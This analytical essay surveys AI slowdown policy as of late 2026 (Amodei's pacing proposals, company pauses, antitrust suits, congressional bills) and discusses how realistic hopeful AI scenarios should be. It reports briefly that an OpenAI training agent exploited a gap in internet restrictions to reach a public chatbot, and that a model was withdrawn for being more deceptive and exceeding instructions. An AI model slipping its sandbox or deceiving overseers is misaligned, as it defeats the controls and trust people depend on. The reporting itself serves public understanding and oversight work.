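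On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that frontier companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.

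A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one, except for safety work. Amodei prefers limits on capability to limits on compute. Under such limits, a company could not go beyond a given level of capability until its safety measures had improved to match, but he doesn't specify the levels.

Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes the passage. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that every relevant country and company joined. The question is fair because only Amodei's first reason depends on rivals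 continuing to build AI.

According to Axios's "AI leaders beg" (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. A start-up founder quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) similarly complains that only companies with large legal teams could cope with the rules. The founder adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

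Amodei's rules would exempt smaller companies, which weakens the charge of regulatory capture, although a start-up that grew into a frontier developer would have to obey rules its rivals had helped to write. The charge is hard to settle from motives alone, because a company trapped in a race and a company protecting its lead would both ask for a law that binds everyone.

Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts it would constrain companies much. He thinks a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. Others wanted much stronger measures. After the September essay, Congressman Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

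#### Britain and China

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, "We need to draw a line in the sand", says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact would be an agreement on principles, and none of those subjects is a limit on how fast AI may improve. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law.

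China's main published statements on AI, from 2023 and 2025, favour international cooperation on safety but don't propose a slowdown. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, as well as unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The following month China's cabinet set a target of more than 90 percent penetration for AI devices and agents by 2030.

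China's objection to supply restrictions is a problem for Amodei, who wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping advanced chips from it. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that they are being asked to accept second place. Plan A at least offers them an equal level of AI in return.

### What companies did

OpenAI has gone furthest in stopping its own work. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its newest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, models learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face hack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models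 it monitors.

The release of GPT-6 Astra followed in early September. On 20 September, an agent in training was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. When its search tool failed, it found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped that run, and then all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models.

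OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Insider's report on the company's new "Control Room", a system that can halt a model within 35 seconds. During the pause, OpenAI used AI agents to search for weaknesses in the services that still connected its training to the outside world. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* says the agents found a way to reach the internet through almost every one.

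OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Altman described the cancellation as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI accepts in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow releases.

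Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period Amodei proposes. Dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security and related work. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Olle Häggström, the mathematician who criticised Bostrom's paper on timing, finds the 14 days absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that full self-improvement would need six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days each time would add 12 weeks in total. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, or less if the older models kept doing useful research during the waits.

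A six-week delay matters more in a close race. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But the delay slows AI progress only a little. Even if all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks, the company would lose about 12 percent of a year's work, far less than it has gained from its recent acceleration.

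Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It may well have planned the releases long before its rivals became cautious, so their caution may not have prompted them. But the releases show how a company that slows down alone risks falling behind, which is why Amodei wants a law.

#### Can companies legally slow down together?

An older proposal, *Coordinated pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023), would have companies stop as a group. When a model failed tests for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause and notify the others, which would pause related work until they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's two pauses match the first half of this plan, but no other company stopped training in response.

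Competition law is one obstacle to companies slowing AI development together. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance.

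Public Citizen and other non-profits also sued the companies in November, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reports. They cite the companies' own warnings about danger. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027. Common safety tests are probably easier to defend in court than an agreement to release fewer products, but they would slow AI less.

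### What the law requires

Some rules already bind AI companies. OpenAI has published a framework to show how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These rules mostly concern how companies assess, manage and disclose risks, and they don't limit how capable a model can be. Anthropic supported several American transparency laws, but by June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought they were no longer enough, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He wanted an agency that could block a dangerous model, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

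The American government has already shown that it can keep a model off the market. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers because officials judged that it had similar abilities. These restrictions limited who could use the models, but the companies remained free to train better ones. The restrictions also count somewhat against Ngo, since export controls exist mainly to keep technology from foreign rivals.

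Three major proposals in Congress would go further, but none had become law by 4 December. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | It sets no binding federal safety standards. |
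| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators would work inside companies, developers would be liable for harm their models do to third parties without being told to, and the government could require limits on how fast abilities grow. |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a separate bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. It also has not passed.

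The SAFE AI Act comes closest of the three regulatory proposals to a rising capability cap. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed it in early December 2026, those measures would not have applied until the middle of 2028, well after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei expects AI agents to become able to do enormous damage.

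## How far should realism constrain a hopeful scenario?

No government has yet capped the abilities of AI, so a hopeful story about a cap has to include at least one unprecedented event. Writers in 2026 could hardly describe slow progress at all if they allowed only likely events, but readers would learn nothing about how to reach a good outcome from a story where anything could happen, such as every government suddenly becoming wise. Scenario writers have tried several rules for staying between these extremes.

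### The rules writers set themselves

Michael Vassar says he assumed some surprising good luck in "Hall of Mirrors" but tried to avoid assumptions he gave less than about a 10 percent chance. He was speaking in *What if narrow AI fractured our shared reality?*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview about the entry.

This rules out miracles, but it applies to each assumption separately, not to the story as a whole. Two independent assumptions with a 10 percent chance each have a 1 percent chance of both coming true, and three have a 0.1 percent chance. Vassar also gave people almost no chance of surviving AGI if it arrived as early as it does in his story. By his own estimate, then, the whole story is far less likely than the minimum probability he set for each assumption.

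He also left out an event he thought could realistically happen, in which mainstream Democrats allow a blatantly rigged election in 2032 to make the comedian Jon Stewart president. His co-author Matija Franklin apparently found this too political and controversial. Writers who aim for realism often have to satisfy two standards, what is likely and what readers will accept, and these can differ widely. In 2022, most readers would probably have laughed at a story in which a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with a commercial AI model four years later. Understanding AI reports that Levent Alpöge did so with Claude in November 2026.

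In October 2025, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed a test for whole plans. Anyone who recommends a policy should write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking "what happens next?" at each point. Being able to write such a story is only a minimum standard, but being unable to is a serious mark against the policy.

Liability law is one of the team's examples. Suppose Congress had passed a law in 2026 that made AI developers pay for any harm their systems caused. In "AI 2027", the company OpenBrain would still have a model it doesn't trust and a Chinese rival two months behind. OpenBrain could lose control of the model if it keeps using it or lose the race if it shuts it down, and the law wouldn't help with either problem.

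Anthony Aguirre, who would rely on liability to hold back AGI, could reply that such a law would have discouraged OpenBrain from building the model. The team also accepts that liability might help a lot in other futures, such as one where criminals are the main danger. But a supporter of liability should ask how likely that future is, and how far they had to depart from their usual expectations to find a story in which the law mattered.

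The test also covers incentives, meaning whether every actor has already done what best serves their interests, given what everyone else is doing. "Hall of Mirrors" has trouble meeting this condition because an investor who could tell AGI from narrow AI would have almost no competition, so the story needs a reason why no such investor acts.

#### How the test changed Plan A

The AI Futures Project found a gap in its own scenario by writing it out. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could program better than any human. They realised that each government would need to check that the other was keeping to the pause, and that much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. So they added a crash programme to an earlier part of the story and called it "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American programme that hurried Covid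 vaccines into use. Writing the story also changed which policies they considered most urgent.

A crash programme is easy to add to a story, however. Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, work on inspections and large-scale monitoring either hasn't started or isn't on track. Yet the story goes from early prototypes to a nearly complete count of the world's AI chips in about three years. He also thinks the writers give both countries the strengths of both systems, with the United States suddenly directing industry as China does and China accepting auditors as the United States does. Scenario scrutiny revealed the missing step but didn't show that the step would succeed.

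A reader objected that leaders often ignore their country's interests. If Xi Jinping insulted President Trump on television, the reader argued, American incentives would stay the same but American policy would change enormously. The reply in the AI Futures Project's comments was that the test is only a sanity check, and that a plan may depend on a president behaving irrationally as long as its author gives a reason to expect that particular irrationality. This rule is sensible, but Plan A doesn't fully meet it, because it simply stipulates that the American government will choose well.

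Daniel Kokotajlo would like policymakers to go further and let an opponent attack their plans in war games. He told Lawfare about games that Japanese commanders played before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one, the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle. A war game can expose an optimistic assumption, but planners still have to be willing to give it up.

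### What detail does to the odds

Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance, and the good ending needs all of them. If the steps are independent, the chance of reaching the end is

0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, or about 11 percent.

Each step would need a probability of about 93 percent for the story to have an even chance of happening. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview by the journalist Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo agrees that a scenario becomes less likely with each added claim. He says the chance of events happening exactly as in "AI 2027" is extremely small.

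The same arithmetic can make almost anything look improbable. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the chances of a series of steps, starting with a 60 percent chance that researchers develop the necessary algorithms in time. One reader suspected double counting, because if the 60 percent already accounts for the chance that the algorithms are too slow, a later step shouldn't lower the estimate again for the same reason.

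Steps in a story also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that in 75 percent of futures two governments trust each other enough to cooperate, and each of the ten steps succeeds 97 percent of the time. In the other 25 percent, each step succeeds only 29 percent of the time. Each step still has an 80 percent chance overall (0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.29), but all ten succeed in about 55 percent of futures, compared with 11 percent if the steps were independent. A writer can therefore defend a long chain of events by naming one cause behind most of them, such as an American government that wants the deal in Plan A. Critics can then concentrate on how likely that cause is.

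There may also be other ways to reach the same end. Another commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* accused it of what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people list many stages and forget that some may be unnecessary. If a good future had five independent routes, each with an 11 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 43 percent. Real routes share obstacles, so the true figure would be lower. For example, Plan A and a full shutdown both need rival governments to agree.

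The objection that the probabilities of many steps multiply to a small number is therefore fair only for the steps a good ending needs. Plan A needs some way to count chips, but it could do without Chinese data centres in Canada. As the AI Futures Project admits, a story doesn't show which details are essential or how confident its authors are in each, and nobody wants to read mid-scene that something happens "with 38% probability". The team puts such information in footnotes and supplements.

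#### Why detailed stories seem likelier

People tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the "simulation heuristic." Because detail makes a story easier to imagine, readers usually judge a detailed story to be more likely, even though the added detail makes it less likely.

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would also occur. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, although both events together can't be more likely than the break alone.

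The AI Futures Project warns that writers can fool themselves in the same way, because a future they have spent months on is much easier to picture than the ones they haven't written. Good prose may strengthen the effect on readers. Scott Alexander rewrote "AI 2027" several times to make it more engaging, but this didn't give readers a better reason to believe it. One reader later accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone there was a year left, or maybe two. Kokotajlo replied that the team had never been that confident. When "AI 2027" came out, his median date for AGI was 2028, and he recalled that his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2030 or 2032.

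Kokotajlo's remedy is to write more scenarios, so that readers see many possible futures instead of one. His team held a contest for them but received only about 15 entries, most of them poor. Even with more writers, scenarios could not cover every possibility. Convergence Analysis, a research group, describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that split the future of AI into 14 uncertain features with a total of 47 possible values, which combine into more than 15 million scenarios.

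Detail can also reveal opportunities and dangers that nobody had considered. While the team was writing "AI 2027", players in one of its war games asked their AI systems to invent a reliable lie detector, though nobody knows whether one is possible. The American and Chinese governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made a treaty much easier to agree on. The American president also used the device to find disloyal officials, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

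### Forecast, recommendation or both?

Vassar mixed forecast and recommendation on purpose. He wanted to show that people can make "a joint prediction and expression of preference" that comes closer to the truth than science fiction and also helps steer society. Richard Ngo, Plan A's paid critic, thinks this kind of mixture causes problems.

Ngo calls "AI 2040: Plan A" an "optimistic forecast". He likes that the format can show how the many details of a good future could fit together. But he says readers can't tell whether the authors included an event because they want it, because they don't mind it, or because they dislike it but think nothing better is feasible.

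Ngo's main example is the date in the title. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and they hand over control in 2040. Ngo would want a far slower handover, because most people couldn't understand or consent to such a change in two years. The authors might agree with him but believe that nothing slower is politically possible. Readers can't tell from the story, because its format leaves out both what the authors think is infeasible and what they think is undesirable.

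Ngo also worries about the political effect. In the scenario, the world makes "five centuries" of progress in five years during what is supposed to be a slowdown. He doubts that anyone wants this, even people who favour fast progress. If even the best-known advocates of delay recommend that pace, people who ask for a slower one may look unreasonable. A guess about what is feasible could then become partly self-fulfilling. The scenario's title includes a date after the deal, although Ngo had advised the authors to remove all such dates.

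Zvi Mowshowitz says the authors would also prefer a slower handover. He reports that Thomas Larsen answered Ngo by pointing to a supplement that separates the plan's aspirational parts from its realistic ones. Mowshowitz himself thinks a story has to follow one path, and that critics would have mocked a scenario without dates. Larsen responded to the related complaint that the authors reinforce talk of a race with China by saying that people in Washington already think this way. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right about the race complaint.

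The supplement is a good answer for careful readers who want to know what the authors believe, but it does little about the political effect, because far more people will see the title than open the supplement. Still, there is little sign so far that Plan A has made slower futures look impossible. Sanders and Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence two months after Plan A came out. Plan A could also have easily avoided much of the confusion by saying in the story itself, at the handover, that its authors would rather wait longer.

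### Does forecasting help?

Writers can also ask other people how likely the steps in their scenarios are. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried this in spring 2023, in a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and AI specialists. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 and asked participants what might lead to each. Metaculus then published the median forecasts.

In "The Pause Perdures", the slow scenario, AI has advanced no further than about the level people then expected of GPT-5, because society has chosen a limit and enforces it. In the history the participants invented for this world, terrorists use a language model in 2026 to collect and fake blackmail material about politicians in five countries. The scandal frightens governments, and the United States leads the world towards a treaty that bans training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. China resists at first, then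 signs in return for access to chips.

| Question | Median forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will developers have to report large training runs by 2026? | 15% | President Biden ordered this in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. |
| Will an open-source model match GPT-4 by 2027? | 45% | Yes |
| Will three of the largest AI companies jointly commit to limit development or release before 2027? | 50% | Company heads backed slower progress in September 2026, but not in a clear joint commitment. |
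| Will the United States and China sign a treaty on transparency about large training runs by 2030? | 16% | Not so far |

Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", so small differences between them mean little. The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how forecasting can help readers judge how likely a story is. A treaty that bans large training runs would presumably be harder to agree on than one that only makes them visible, so anyone who accepted the 16 percent forecast should have given the treaty version of "The Pause Perdures" a lower chance.

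The participants also gave a 10 percent chance that the United States would limit training compute by 2025, or 30 percent if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first. Many scenario writers use an accident to bring about a slowdown, and the participants agreed that one would help, but they thought it would probably not be enough.

The story assumes that China has not trained a model as good as GPT-4 by the time of the pause. That assumption proved badly wrong. Sebastian Raschka calculates in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) that the best downloadable model is Chinese and only about three months behind the best closed ones.

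Convergence Analysis is doubtful about relying on forecasts alone, partly because forecasters in a 2019 Metaculus tournament on AI did only slightly better than chance. It suggests using scenarios to find the questions worth forecasting. If a policy works in every scenario, we don't need to know which is most likely, but if it works only when progress is slow, we need to estimate the chance of slow progress. Using scenarios to choose what to forecast seems sensible, even when the estimate is rough.

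#### The record of two detailed scenarios

Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021) is the best evidence that detailed scenarios can be accurate. He wrote it in about two months of half-time work. Sun found that much of it resembled the world she knew in 2025, including confusing reports of deceptive AI that might be exaggerated. Writing the scenario year by year also led Kokotajlo to ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull, approved answers and that customers would then demand more personality. But he was wrong about some things, such as how persuasive AI would be.

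"AI 2027" took five people more than half a year, and over 100 others commented on a draft. Mowshowitz calls it remarkably accurate so far, though it underestimated AI companies' revenue. Its most important prediction, that companies will automate AI research during 2027, isn't due yet. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when he began writing, 2028 at publication, 2030 near the end of 2025, and about 2028 again by August 2026.

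This is a better record than most people have, but it doesn't prove the method works in general. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of people in the field could have done as well in 2021 but were too busy to try. Few people publish such detailed scenarios, and readers are more likely to remember one that came true.

Kokotajlo's successful predictions are also mostly about technology and business. For political events in "AI 2027", the team asked people in Washington and picked a best guess, and he says nobody really knew. An early draft had California's AI safety bill SB 1047 becoming law, but the governor vetoed it before the scenario was published. A hopeful scenario about a slowdown depends mainly on politics, so his good record on technology only weakly supports it.

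### What writers should disclose about slow progress

Realism should constrain a scenario most on matters that nobody in it can choose, such as whether current methods stop improving or alignment turns out to be easy. A writer can't recommend these outcomes, so if a good ending depends on a technical plateau, the writer has to defend the plateau as a forecast. If people in the story slow AI down deliberately, the slowdown can be improbable, because the story may be meant to make it more likely. But the writer still has to explain who must act and why they would.

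Some writers already state their assumptions openly. *AI in 2035*, by stdm, begins a hopeful scenario by assuming no fundamental leaps towards AGI. It changes a few assumptions, follows them realistically for 10 to 15 years and adds "a pinch of hope". It calls its assumptions "mild", which would be hard to defend for the AGI assumption at the end of 2026, but readers can see that assumption immediately and disagree with it. The Government Office for Science tells readers that the real future will probably combine parts of several of its scenarios, and CFG says it chose its five scenarios partly because they were thought-provoking.

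Five pieces of information would remove most of the confusion about a scenario with slow progress. The table gives them for the two scenarios that their authors have explained at greatest length.

| What readers need to know | "Hall of Mirrors" | "AI 2040: Plan A" |
|---|---|---|
| What slows AI down? | High costs, political hostility, scarce experts, some deliberate limits, and little demand for AGI | A deal between the United States and China |
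| Do the authors expect this? | Vassar expects AGI to come even more slowly than in the story. | No. They recommend it. |
| How likely do they think it is? | Vassar gives no figure for the pace. | 3 to 15 percent, depending on the author |
| What if progress is fast instead? | Vassar thinks people would almost certainly not survive. | Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people. |
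| What would show that the assumption had failed? | AI outside quarantine does important original mathematics. | AI research becomes fully automatic before the deal takes effect. |

Vassar gave most of his answers in an interview more than a year after the contest, so people who read only the entry would not have known whether he thought slow progress likely, necessary or merely convenient. His claim about original mathematics was more useful because readers could check it.
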